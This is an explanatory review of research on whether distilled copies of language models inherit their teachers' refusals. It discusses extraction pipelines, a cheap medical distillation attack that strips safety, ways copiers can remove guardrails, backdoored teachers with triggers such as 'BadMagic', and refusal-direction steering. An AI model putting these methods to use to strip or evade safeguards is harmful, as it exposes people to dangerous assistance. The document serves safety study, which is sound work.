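# Can a model be trained so that copies of it learn its refusals?

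## How a model is copied from its answers, and what a refusal is

Distillation is the training of one AI model, called the student or copy, on the outputs of another, called the teacher. Developers use it openly to turn their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but competitors also use it without permission. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of copying American models in this way. The worry is that a copy can gain much of the teacher's skill but few of its safeguards. Anthropic wrote in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that illicit copies of its Claude models are "unlikely to retain" these safeguards.

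Suppose a person or company, the copier, puts a million programming questions to a model, the teacher, that reliably refuses to help with weapons. Every answer is working code with some explanation, and none is a refusal, because none of the questions concerned weapons. The copier trains its own model, the student, on these answers and releases it. Someone then asks the student for help with a chemical weapon. Does the student refuse? If it does, did training on the coding answers contribute to the refusal? And could the teacher's developer have trained the teacher so that its coding answers would teach a student to refuse?

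### From prompts to a trained copy

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, divide model extraction into writing queries, collecting responses and training the student. In practice, a filtering step comes before training.

The copier first chooses prompts, which can range widely to reproduce the teacher's general behaviour or focus on one valuable skill. For the narrower approach, Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Such a prompt looks like ordinary use unless it arrives in tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

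Next the copier sends the prompts through the teacher's API, the interface programs use to query a model, and stores the answers. These stored pairs of prompt and answer are the extraction data. Copiers also want the reasoning trace, the working that a model writes before its final answer. Companies usually hide the full trace from users (Frontier Model Forum, *Adversarial Distillation*, 2026), so some copiers show the model a finished answer and ask it to write out the reasoning that might have led to it.

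The copier then filters the answers. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe copiers with elaborate quality checks, built partly to detect answers that the teacher's developer has deliberately spoiled. In a laboratory version, *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026) drew four answers to each multiple-choice question from a teacher and kept the first correct one. A copier of code can run the programs and discard those that fail. This also discards refusals, because they contain no working code, even if the copier isn't trying to remove them.

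Last, the copier trains the student. The student is seldom a blank slate. It is usually an existing chat model, here called the starting model, with some refusals of its own. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts it to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

L(θ) = Σ −log p(y | x; θ)

The sum runs over every pair in the extraction data, where x is the prompt and y is the teacher's answer. θ is the student's parameters, the billions of numbers that training changes, and p(y | x; θ) is the probability that a student with those parameters would write exactly y in reply to x. The minus sign and the logarithm turn a high probability into a small loss.

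Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the loss on an answer is the sum of the losses on its tokens. If the student gave the teacher's next token a probability of one half, the loss on that token is about 0.7. If it gave the token one chance in a hundred, the loss is about 4.6. Training therefore adjusts the student most where it was least likely to write what the teacher wrote. Only the answer counts towards the loss. *SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard practice of masking the prompt so that the student does not learn to imitate the questions.

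In the coding example, no term of this sum involves weapons. But the parameters that shift to fit the coding answers also produce the copy's reply to the weapons request, so that reply will probably change somewhat. The loss does not determine the direction of the change, and most of the disagreement about inherited refusals concerns this side effect.

### Text, probabilities and on-policy distillation

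An outside copier of a model such as GPT-5 or Claude normally gets only text, as Chen and colleagues point out. A company that distils its own model can also see the probability that this model, the teacher, computes for each possible next token at every position. The text shows only the token that was picked. Training on the full set of probabilities also shows the student, the model being trained as a copy, the alternatives, including unlikely ones that may never appear in the collected text. *On-Policy Distillation*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, notes that text sampled from the teacher gives an unbiased estimate of the same probabilities. Training on text therefore has the same objective, but with less information per answer.

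In both of these methods the student studies text that the teacher wrote. On-policy distillation turns this round: the student writes, and the teacher scores what it has written. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, present it as a cure for a mismatch, since a student that has only ever seen the teacher's text has no practice in recovering from its own mistakes. A common score for each token is

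log S(token) − log T(token)

where S is the probability that the student gave to the token it wrote and T is the probability that the teacher gives to the same token in the same place. Training lowers the average of this difference, known as the reverse KL divergence, which reaches zero when student and teacher behave identically. In one of Thinking Machines' examples, a small student treats a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic. The teacher's scores penalise the phrases where the reasoning goes astray. They leave the wrong final answer alone, because it follows predictably from what came before.

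The student thus determines which text is scored, and the teacher supplies the probabilities (*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, 2026). If the copier's prompts include a harmful request and the student begins to comply, a teacher that would have refused gives that text a low probability, and training moves the student away from it. If the prompts are all about code, the student never writes such text, so the teacher never gives it a low probability.

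Exact scores require the teacher's probabilities, but copiers who have only its text can use substitutes. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a second model, a discriminator, to distinguish the student's answers from the teacher's, and rewarded the student for answers it could not distinguish. Their 14-billion-parameter student came close to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, on an automatic test of chat quality. Chen and colleagues use a simpler method, pairing each teacher answer with the starting model's own answer to the same prompt and training the student to prefer the teacher's. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) defines on-policy feedback as feedback on what the current student writes. Ye and colleagues' method meets this definition but requires training a second model, while Chen and colleagues' method meets it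 only partly because its comparison answers were written by the model before training.

### Filters, refusals and harm avoidance

Talk of a model's "safeguards" runs together some quite different things, and they do not have the same chance of reaching a copy.

Some safeguards are filters that run outside the model. Anthropic uses separate classifiers, programs that sort text into permitted and forbidden, to check Claude's answers as they stream out, and these can cut an answer off. The API labels such a block a "refusal", although the model itself has declined nothing. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warned programmers that they would get no refusal message with the block, only the part of the answer that had already arrived. A later version adds a category and an explanation, but in a separate data field, not in the model's reply. Training on answers cannot copy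 this kind of filter, so a copier who wants one has to build it. The filter is not in the teacher's parameters, and it leaves only cut-off text in the extraction data, which most copiers would throw away.

Strictly, a refusal is a reply that the model itself writes to decline a request. It is text like any other, so a student trained on enough refusals could in principle learn to produce them the same way it learns to produce code. The case in the example is harder because the extraction data contain no refusals.

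Harm avoidance is how often a model gives up some of its objective to avoid a stated risk of harm to people. Tang and Yen measure it with ManagerBench, a test by Simhi and colleagues in which a model plays a manager who must choose between an operational goal and somebody's safety. The scenarios contain no forbidden requests, so the model has nothing to refuse. A tendency like this could show in ordinary answers, such as a script that backs up a database before deleting it, so a copy could in principle learn it even if the copier never asks about anything dangerous.

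A model's harm avoidance can change while its refusals stay nearly the same. Tang and Yen trained two versions of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, towards opposite choices in such dilemmas. One version avoided harm in 25% of the ManagerBench scenarios and the other in 56%. But on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, they complied with 5.5% and 5.0% of requests respectively. A copy that has learned its teacher's tendency to protect bystanders may therefore still answer the question about chemical weapons.

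### What counts as transfer

Counting the harmful requests a student refuses before and after distillation is misleading by itself, because fine-tuning on harmless material can change refusals even if the student learns nothing of its teacher's values. In *Unforgotten Safety* (2025), attacks on two small open models succeeded more often after fine-tuning on school mathematics, sentiment labels or code. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), which covers 138 fine-tuned models, reports that some harmless training sets weaken refusal and others do not.

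The remedy is to train a second student from the same starting model on the same prompts, but with answers from a different teacher. The numbers below are invented and show the percentage of harmful test requests that each model refuses.

| Invented case | Starting model | Student of the careful teacher | Student of a different teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any teacher's answers help | 40 | 60 | 60 |
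| The careful teacher's answers limit the loss | 70 | 55 | 40 |
| Only the careful teacher's answers help | 40 | 60 | 40 |

In the top row, the careful teacher's student gains 20 points over the starting model, but the other teacher's student gains just as much, so a comparison with the starting model alone would wrongly credit the careful teacher. In the middle row, the careful teacher's student loses 15 points, half as much as the other student, and the same comparison would miss what the careful teacher passed on. A developer who compared only the two students in that row would see a lead of 15 points and might conclude that distillation had made the copy safer, when the copy is less guarded than the starting model.

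Transfer is a difference between students caused by which teacher answered the prompts. Comparing a student with its starting model shows whether it gained refusals or only lost fewer. Even then, a 15-point lead for the careful teacher's student could mean that the careful teacher helped or that the other teacher did unusual harm. To help separate these explanations, Tang and Yen include a third student, trained on answers that the careful teacher gave before its special training.

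Their measurements show how much a student's compliance can change for reasons unrelated to its teacher's disposition. On SORRY-Bench, another set of harmful requests, the small model Qwen2.5-7B complied with 34% before distillation and 41% to 49% afterwards, depending on which version of Qwen3-32B had written the answers. Granite-4.1-8B, an IBM model trained on the same three sets of answers, complied with 33% before and 22% to 25% afterwards. Whether compliance rises or falls can therefore depend on the starting model, and a researcher who tested only one student could draw the wrong conclusion about the answers. The teachers refused at nearly the same rate, so these figures do not test whether a difference in refusing can pass to a copy.

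The two sets of answers also have to match in everything except the teacher. If one teacher solves harder problems, the filter will keep harder problems from it, and the students will differ for that reason alone. Tang and Yen kept only questions that every version of the teacher had answered correctly at least once. In an early attempt at building the teachers, a version trained in the same format on material unrelated to the trait showed 68% of the shift they had been trying to produce, which taught them the value of a control. Repeating the training with a different random seed sometimes moved a student's harm avoidance by 4 to 9 points, so a single five-point gap could be due to chance. A copy that declines everything would get a perfect score on harmful requests, so a test of transfer must also count how often the copy declines harmless ones, which is called over-refusal.

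### Who does the copying

Whether any transferred safeguard lasts depends partly on what the copier wants.

Some copiers want the copy to keep the safeguards. The clearest case is a company that shrinks its own model to make it cheaper to run. The company can see the teacher's probabilities, and it can deliberately include harmful requests and the teacher's refusals in the training data. It therefore has little need for the copy to learn refusals from coding answers, though it would presumably welcome the extra protection.

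Other copiers want a student that doesn't refuse. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that unauthorised distillation can strip guardrails from the resulting models, as Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Such a copier can delete every refusal from the data, then train the student on harmful examples if it still refuses some requests.

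Between them is the indifferent copier, who wants a good programming model and does not care whether it refuses the weapons question. A company can be indifferent to one kind of restraint and care about another. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, collected coding and reasoning answers from Claude and also had it write "censorship-safe" replies to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to steer away from those subjects. The teacher's training could matter most for the indifferent copier, who will not add refusals and has no reason to remove them unless they make the copy worse at code.

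## The case that a copy cannot learn refusals its data never show

The plainest reply to the question about the chemical weapon is that a million coding answers contain nothing from which a student could learn to refuse. Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, build an attack on this idea. Their attacker collects only successful answers to harmless questions, and expects a copy with the teacher's skill and none of its refusals. Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

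1. Copiers want skills, so they ask the teacher for demonstrations of skills.
2. The extraction data therefore contain no harmful requests, and so no refusals.
3. The loss counts only the prompts in the extraction data.
4. So nothing in the training makes the copy refuse a harmful request.

The premise about what copiers want has good support. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists the usual targets as coding, data analysis, logical reasoning and agentic work, in which a model uses tools to carry out a long task. The largest campaign it describes, by Alibaba, peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day and targeted software engineering and similar work. Data on that scale may still contain harmful requests, but the argument assumes for now that they don't. The premise about the loss follows from the loss formula.

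Suppose the extraction data contain only two prompts, and two toy models, A and B, assign the same probability to each of the teacher's answers.

| Prompt | In the data? | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a string | Yes | Gives the teacher's answer probability 0.8 | Gives the teacher's answer probability 0.8 |
| Sort a list | Yes | Gives the teacher's answer probability 0.6 | Gives the teacher's answer probability 0.6 |
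| Make a nerve agent | No | Refuses 99 times in 100 | Refuses once in 100 |

The loss on the string prompt is −log 0.8, about 0.22, and on the list prompt −log 0.6, about 0.51. Both models therefore have a total loss of 0.73, although one is safe and the other is dangerous. If A and B agree on every harmless prompt, neither a million more harmless answers nor the teacher's full probabilities on those prompts will distinguish them. A single harmful request would distinguish them. If we add the nerve-agent prompt to the data with a refusal as its answer, treating all refusals as one answer for simplicity, A's loss rises by 0.01 and B's by 4.6.

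### What the argument leaves open

The toy models prove that a copy can reach low loss on harmless prompts and still not refuse. They don't prove the stronger claim in this view's title, that a copy cannot learn refusals absent from its data.

This argument has a gap, because it would apply equally to coding, where copies do solve problems that were not in the extraction data. People make copies for that reason. Two models can agree on every coding problem in the data, and so have the same loss, but disagree on a problem the copier never collected. By the reasoning above, nothing in the training makes the copy solve that new problem. Which of the two models the training produces depends on the starting model and on side effects that the loss does not determine.

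The toy models also agree *exactly* on harmless prompts, and real models may not. Training a teacher to refuse could cause small changes throughout its ordinary answers, and a student that matches those answers closely could pick up some of the tendency to refuse. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) report a similar effect, known as subliminal learning, in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*. They artificially steered two teachers, distilled them on harmless data alone, and found the steered behaviour in the students' replies to harmful requests.

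The argument also doesn't show that a copy will lose refusals its starting model already has, because no term in the loss penalizes the copy for keeping them. The claim that a copy will end up less guarded than its starting model needs a further reason or an experiment to support it.

### A medical copy that came out less safe

Jahan and Sun sent 48,000 medical questions to a teacher, the medical model Meditron-7B, and kept 25,000 of the question-and-answer pairs, all harmless. They used these to train a student from LLaMA-3 8B with LoRA, which saves compute by training a small number of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. The whole attack cost about $12. They gave 50 harmful requests to the teacher, the starting model and the student, and used a classifier, LLaMA Guard, to judge the replies. They later repeated the test with 5,000 machine-written harmful prompts.

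| Model | Gave a substantive answer (50 prompts) | Unsafe reply (50 prompts) | Unsafe reply (5,000 prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron-7B, the teacher | 14% | 66% | 49% |
| LLaMA-3 8B, the starting model | 78% | 46% | 48% |
| The student | 94% | 86% | 65% |

Jahan and Sun conclude that skill transfers but safety does not. The 50 hand-written prompts are enough to show that the student became less safe than the starting model. The two models received different safety verdicts on 22 of them, and the counts imply that the student gave the unsafe reply in 21 of those cases, which is far too lopsided to be chance. The size of the drop is less certain. The gap between the models is 40 points on the hand-written prompts but 18 on the 5,000 paraphrases of them, though the paraphrases add less independent evidence than their number suggests.

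The claim about *inheritance* is much weaker, mainly because two thirds of the replies from Meditron, the teacher, were themselves unsafe. A perfect copy of it would also have been less safe than the starting model. The student and Meditron received the same verdict on 40 of the 50 prompts, and the student had exactly ten more unsafe replies, so it must have failed on every prompt where Meditron failed and on ten others. Nearly any model might reply badly to some of those prompts. Still, a reader could take these counts as evidence that unsafe behaviour passed from teacher to student through harmless data, which would contradict the lesson that nothing about safety gets through.

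That reading depends on whether the refusal column or the safety column is the better guide. Meditron gave a substantive answer to only 14% of the requests, yet 66% of its replies were rated unsafe. For both figures to be right, at least 26 of its 50 replies must have counted as both refusals and unsafe. One printed example suggests how this could happen. Asked how someone could fake a heart attack, Meditron replied that it was possible but unethical and inadvisable. A rule that detects disapproval might score that reply as a refusal, and a safety classifier might still flag it. If the refusal column is the better guide, Meditron was good at refusing and its student learned nothing from it, but if the safety column is better, Meditron had little safety to pass on.

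The student also probably wasn't a close copy of its teacher. On BERTScore, a measure of how close two texts are in meaning, its harmless answers scored 0.42 against Meditron's, while the starting model's had scored 0.50 before training on the teacher's answers. Another measure of similarity rose slightly, from 0.32 to 0.35. If the student hardly learned how its teacher answers medical questions, it is a poor test of whether a faithful copy would learn the teacher's refusals.

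No student was trained on the same questions with answers from another source. Among students trained on different portions of the Meditron data, 68% of replies were unsafe after training on about 1,000 answers to questions from one medical collection, and 84% were unsafe after more than 20,000 from another. So the amount and kind of material matter. Any large set of medical questions with straightforward answers might have had the same effect, whoever wrote the answers.

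### Harmless training wears refusals away

There is good independent reason to suspect the training itself. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) summarises an early and much-cited finding from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi and colleagues, 2023) as showing that fine-tuning can damage a model's safety even when nobody intends it to.

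Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, extend this to distillation proper. They took three pairs of chat models from the LLaMA, Gemma and Qwen families and distilled the larger model in each pair (the teacher) into the smaller one (the student), using 15,000 everyday instructions. Half of the loss came from the data set's reference answers and half from the teacher's probabilities. Both teacher and student already refused most harmful requests before distillation.

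Budathoki and colleagues were mainly interested in the chat template, the control tokens that software puts around a user's message to mark who is speaking and where the model's reply starts. They trained some students with these tokens and others on the same text without them, then tested every student with the tokens in place, as they would be in real use. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded for each student, on the test where that student's result changed most.

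| Student and test | Before training | Teacher, no chat markers | Teacher, chat markers | Reference answers only, chat markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B, HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 | 22.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 | 31.9 |

On AdvBench, an easier set of harmful instructions, the rise with chat markers was only two to six points, so the damage depends on the request. But the direction is consistent, and the markers make a large difference.

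A likely reason is that a refusal would begin at the marker that opens the model's reply. A student trained on thousands of examples in which that marker leads straight into a helpful answer practices answering in the same setting where users will later make harmful requests. A student trained without the markers learns much the same content, but in a format that users never see. The students' activations fit this account. Training with chat markers shifted the direction associated with refusing and left harmful and harmless prompts harder to tell apart, while training without them largely preserved both the direction and the separation between prompts.

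The LLaMA student improved less at following ordinary instructions when the markers were left out. Its score rose from 19.8 to 24.8 without them and to 29.0 with them. A copier who wants a good chat model will presumably include the markers, and with them the student loses more refusals.

The last column of the table shows students trained on reference answers alone, with no teacher, a comparison the medical study lacked. Gemma and Qwen lost about as many refusals this way as they did when a safety-trained teacher supplied half of the training loss, and LLaMA lost fewer. On these tests, the teacher's tendency to refuse did not visibly help its student keep refusing. This supports the missing-data argument better than the medical study does, because these teachers did have refusals to pass on.

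Budathoki and colleagues also ran versions in which only the teacher or only the student saw the chat markers, and concluded that the student's format is the main cause. But for Gemma on SORRY-Bench, markers raised successful attacks by 2 points when only the student saw them, by 1 when only the teacher did, and by 35 when both did. LLaMA on HarmBench shows the same pattern, with changes of about +1, −1 and +28 in the same order. The effect seems to depend on the combination, with the teacher's probabilities contributing something. Another possibility is that a student learns less of everything when its format doesn't match its teacher's.

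Models distilled from reasoning models can become less safe in some ways and safer in others. Kini and colleagues compared distilled reasoning models with matched chat models and found that the safety score on a set of adversarial harmful requests fell from 80% to 20%. Toxic language under ordinary prompts barely changed, at 20% against 18%. Refusals of harmless questions about right and wrong rose from under 1% to 32%. Under prompts designed to extract personal information, the distilled models leaked it 50% of the time, against 97% for the chat models.

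So these students refused more of the requests they should have answered and fewer of those they should have refused. The missing-data argument predicts neither the gain in privacy nor the new refusals. The comparison can't show where they came from, because the matched chat model may not be the model the student started from, and no student of a different teacher was included. It does show that distillation doesn't simply remove refusals.

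### A refusal that only a trigger sets off

A cleaner test is to give the teacher a refusal that almost never shows in its ordinary answers, then look for that refusal in the student. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) did this in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, using a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. They trained teachers from the Qwen and Gemma families to refuse whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt and to behave normally otherwise. One trigger was the made-up word "BadMagic", two were numbers, and one was a combination of common words. The teachers refused 98.5% to 100% of the triggered prompts.

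The students then trained on either 3,000 of the teacher's answers to general questions or 3,000 number sequences it had written, neither of which included triggered refusals. Students trained on text alone did not learn the refusals. They refused 1.72% of triggered prompts on average, compared with 2.19% for the starting models.

By contrast, students trained on the teacher's probabilities for the same prompts refused about 20% of triggered prompts on average. The highest rate was 85.5%, for a Gemma student. Its trigger consisted of words such as "name" and "many", chosen because they are frequent in the training questions, so the student had seen those words in training. But with the trigger "BadMagic", which has no such connection to the data, the same student still refused 41.5% of triggered prompts, compared with 4% for its starting model.

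The toy models A and B were indistinguishable because they gave identical probabilities on every harmless prompt. The backdoored teachers' training had evidently changed their probabilities on ordinary questions slightly, but rarely enough to change which word they wrote. A student could learn from these changes only if it saw the probabilities. So the claim that a copy cannot learn refusals its data never show is false for a company distilling its own model. For an outside copier who gets only text, the claim looks about right, at least for this kind of refusal.

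A triggered refusal resembles an ordinary one in that the teacher answers normally until a certain kind of prompt arrives. In other ways the backdoor is close to a worst case for transfer. Its trigger is arbitrary, and nothing else in the teacher's behaviour is connected with it, because Mansurov and colleagues trained the teacher to be normal everywhere else. A request for a nerve agent is not arbitrary, since a student that starts as a chat model already has some representation of harm. A teacher that refuses such requests may also add a warning about solvent fumes to a harmless chemistry answer. The experiment shows that text does not carry an isolated refusal, but not whether it can carry one that belongs to a wider pattern of caution. Mansurov and colleagues also ran most of the conditions only once, although the result for text was much the same across four students and four triggers.

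### Does DeepSeek's censorship reach its students?

Political censorship is a useful stand-in for refusal because developers deliberately train it into a model and it appears only on certain subjects. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) studied this censorship in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, written for CTGT, a San Francisco company that builds models for finance. They trained students from OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models on financial reasoning problems, with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash as the teacher.

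The developers wrote 152 pairs of prompts to separate censorship from a general reluctance to discuss grim subjects. Each pair had one question about China and one about a comparable matter elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor. Four AI judges scored each answer from 0 to 100, and their scores closely matched a sample of human scores. On the core political pairs, the teacher was 45 points more censored about China than about the other country. In *Show HN*, the developer's announcement on the forum Hacker News, cgorlla reports that every student stayed within one point of its starting model.

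Readers there objected that the result was obvious, since nobody would expect answers about finance to convey opinions on Tiananmen Square. The developers replied that the data had to be unrelated to China. Otherwise a student could have learned the censorship directly, and the test would not have shown whether it leaks through unrelated material. They also noted that, according to research on subliminal learning, no leak would be expected when teacher and student come from different starting models, as these did.

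The reply is fair, but the test was still undemanding. One critic quoted the write-up as reporting 220 training prompts and 176 examples of the student's own corrected work, far fewer than the millions of exchanges in a commercial campaign. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* points out further limits. The study covers only one pair of models, leaves out prompts that would trigger general safety rules, and does not establish why the censorship failed to transfer to the student.

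A result from the same month points the other way. Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, trained a small Llama model on answers by the Chinese model Qwen to 20,000 prompts of many kinds. A classifier flagged four of the examples as China-sensitive, and Conmy removed them. When asked about subjects such as the treatment of the Uyghurs, the trained Llama still denied about 35% of the documented facts, compared with about 1% before this training and about 44% for Qwen.

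It is unclear why the two tests disagree, but they differ in important ways. Conmy used about a hundred times as many examples, and his covered general subjects, while the other test used narrow finance problems. He mentions follow-up work suggesting that his result may come from ordinary political content, which a filter for China would let through. His Llama also had no chat training, so it had no settled habits for the teacher's to displace, whereas GPT-OSS did. A typical copier falls between the two, starting from a chat model but training it on a very large, fairly broad set of answers.

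Conmy's result is the most direct challenge here to the missing-data argument as it applies to text. The student learned the behaviour even though hardly any of the data showed it and the student came from a different model family. The result concerns false statements more than refusals, and a raw model is easy to influence. But it shows that establishing that a behaviour is absent from the data is harder than it sounds, because a data set can contain nothing on a forbidden subject and still contain plenty of text that goes with a certain attitude to it.

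### Why skills might pass where safeguards do not

Anthropic presented the most worrying version of the missing-data view in its September 2026 report. It wrote that a model distilled from a frontier model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the collected exchanges "contain little about those subjects", but that Claude's safeguards do not transfer.

Anthropic bases the claim about skills on its own research, without giving figures, and cites no experiment for the claim about safeguards. The safeguards claim is partly true by definition, because Claude's safeguards include filters outside the model, which no student could learn. For the model's own refusals, the two claims are hard to reconcile without a further explanation, because if missing data kept refusals from passing to the student, it should have kept biology from passing too.

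One explanation is that general reasoning shows in nearly every answer, while refusal shows in very few. A coding answer, a proof and a spreadsheet analysis all demonstrate how to break a problem into steps and check the result, so thousands of terms in the loss push the student in the same direction. The student can then apply the improved reasoning to whatever biology its starting model had already learned. Mansurov and colleagues found a similar contrast. Besides the backdoored teachers, they trained others on school science questions. A small Qwen student trained on such a teacher's answers to *general* questions rose from 50% to 57% on a science test, while a student of an ordinary teacher scored 49%. Knowledge passed through text about other subjects, but the triggered refusals did not. They explain that a broad trait changes the teacher's output at many positions, while a narrow conditional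 rule changes it only where the condition holds.

Another possibility is that the student learns to comply from the data, because every example in them shows a request being answered. On this view, the student of a coding teacher learns both how to write code and that a request is followed by an answer. The effect of chat markers fits this view, as does the fact that Gemma and Qwen lost the same refusals without a teacher. But it can't fully explain the results, because the harm is not universal. Tang and Yen's Granite student, for example, complied with fewer harmful requests after distillation on ordinary answers than before.

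Some of the asymmetry may also come from how researchers measure it. They count it as successful transfer when a student gains part of its teacher's skill, but a student that gains part of its teacher's caution may still fail most safety tests. A more skilful student can also look less safe without being any more willing to answer harmful requests. In the medical study, the share of harmful requests that got a substantive answer rose by 16 points from starting model to student, while the share of unsafe replies rose by 40. The two measures aren't consistent enough to support a firm conclusion, but taken at face value they suggest that much of the increase in unsafe replies came from what the replies contained. The starting model may describe a dangerous procedure too vaguely for the classifier to flag it, while the student describes the same procedure in enough medical detail to be flagged.

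These explanations lead to different predictions about a teacher model that a developer has trained so that copies will learn its refusals. If copies don't learn refusals because refusals are rare and conditional, then they should learn caution much as they learn a skill, as long as the teacher shows it in a large share of its ordinary answers. But if the cause is that every example teaches compliance, a cautious answer to a coding question still teaches the copy to comply. The copy might then write more careful code and be just as willing to help with a weapon.

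## The case that values pass to a copy through ordinary answers

If training a teacher to be careful also slightly changes its answers about sorting lists or cell biology, a student that learns to reproduce those answers might become more careful too. The argument from missing data instead assumes that refusal is a separate habit that shows only when somebody makes a harmful request.

### A preference for owls, learned from numbers

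Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) provide the best-known evidence for this in *Subliminal Learning*. They instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on the numbers came to prefer owls too. *Nature* published a later version of the work in 2026.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, ran the same procedure on open models. They gave the teacher an instruction such as "You love cats", discarded any output that referred to cats, and fine-tuned the same model, without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining sequences. They then asked it 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal was. The preference passed to it through code and paraphrased text as well as numbers.

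Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that makes the result less mysterious. Suppose teacher and student start with the same parameters, and extra training moves the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ_T. The student then takes one small training step towards the teacher's outputs, on any prompts at all. In the simplest case, where the loss is half the squared difference between the two models' outputs, the student's step Δ_S satisfies

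Δ_S · Δ_T ≈ η‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. J is a table of slopes showing how much each output changes when each parameter changes, so JΔ_T is roughly how much the extra training changed the teacher's answers to these prompts. The left side is positive when the student's and teacher's movements point partly the same way. The right side is a square, so it can't be negative, and the student's step therefore never takes it in the opposite direction from the teacher's. If the teacher's extra training was a small step to reduce some other loss, such as a penalty for failing to refuse, the student's step tends to reduce that loss too.

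The theorem doesn't contradict the two toy models that agreed on every harmless prompt. If the extra training left the teacher's harmless answers exactly as they were, JΔ_T is zero and nothing passes to the student. If it changed them slightly, something passes, but perhaps very little. For example, suppose a model has only two parameters, a and b, both starting at zero. Its coding output is a + 0.1b, and its tendency to refuse is b. Safety training raises the teacher's b to 1, which shifts its coding output from 0 to 0.1. A student trained on that output can match it by changing either parameter, but it mostly changes a, which has ten times the effect. It ends with a at about 0.099 and b at about 0.01, so it matches the teacher's coding output but has only about 1% of the teacher's tendency to refuse. A real student has to match many different outputs at once, which leaves it less freedom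 to do so without changing the parameters the teacher changed.

The theorem also covers only the student's first step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes it as a local result, which does not guarantee that long training stays aligned with the change in the teacher. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, to which they added three meaningless outputs. The teacher learned the digits. The student started with the same parameters and learned only to match the teacher's meaningless outputs on images of random noise. It then recognised 55% of real digits on average, where guessing would get 10%. The student's training steps pointed only very slightly towards digit recognition, and about a fifth of them didn't point that way at all. But when Kitkana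 and Arora removed this slight component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the meaningless outputs as well as before.

### Why the effect usually stops at a different base model

Subliminal learning works mainly when the student starts from the same model as the teacher. The theorem gives one reason. Δ_T is a change from a particular set of parameters, so it has no clear meaning for a model that starts from different ones.

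Blank and colleagues offer a more concrete explanation. They found that an instruction to love cats acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activations as it runs. The student learns nearly the same vector. Adding the vector makes the model favour cats and also changes which numbers it writes. A student with the same parameters can therefore predict the teacher's numbers better by learning the vector, which also makes the student favour cats. In a different model, the vector for cats changes the numbers differently, so learning it doesn't help with the prediction. Adding OLMo's own vectors to OLMo made it worse at predicting the numbers written by a similarly instructed Qwen model.

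This explanation also predicts which traits will pass. Blank and colleagues tested preferences for 16 animals on Qwen. For four of them, including raccoons and frogs, adding the vector directly did not change the model's stated favourite, and none of those four preferences passed to a student.

This limit applies to most copiers. Someone who copies Claude into a Qwen or Llama model has a student with a different base, and a company that shrinks its own large model into a small one usually does too. The training method may also matter. Blank and colleagues saw subliminal learning only with LoRA, not when they trained all of the student's parameters. The language-model studies discussed below all used LoRA or a close variant, so they may overstate the effect for a copier who can afford full training.

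### Weakened refusals in harmless answers

Refusal is a good candidate for this kind of transfer between models that share a base, because Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that it depends largely on a single direction in a chat model's activations. Konig and colleagues estimated this direction by comparing a model's activations on 148 harmful and 165 harmless prompts. They subtracted some of it from the teacher's activations as the teacher answered 1,000 harmless prompts, and trained a student from the same base model on the answers. They also trained a control student on the unaltered teacher's answers to the same prompts.

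The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests drew an unsafe reply, as judged by GPT-4.1.

| Strength of steering | Llama-2 teacher | Its student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Its student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| −0.10 | 14 | 1 | 23 | 12 |
| −0.15 | 45 | 5 | 59 | 25 |
| −0.20 | 94 | 25 | 83 | 41 |
| −0.25 | 97 | 33 | 92 | 60 |

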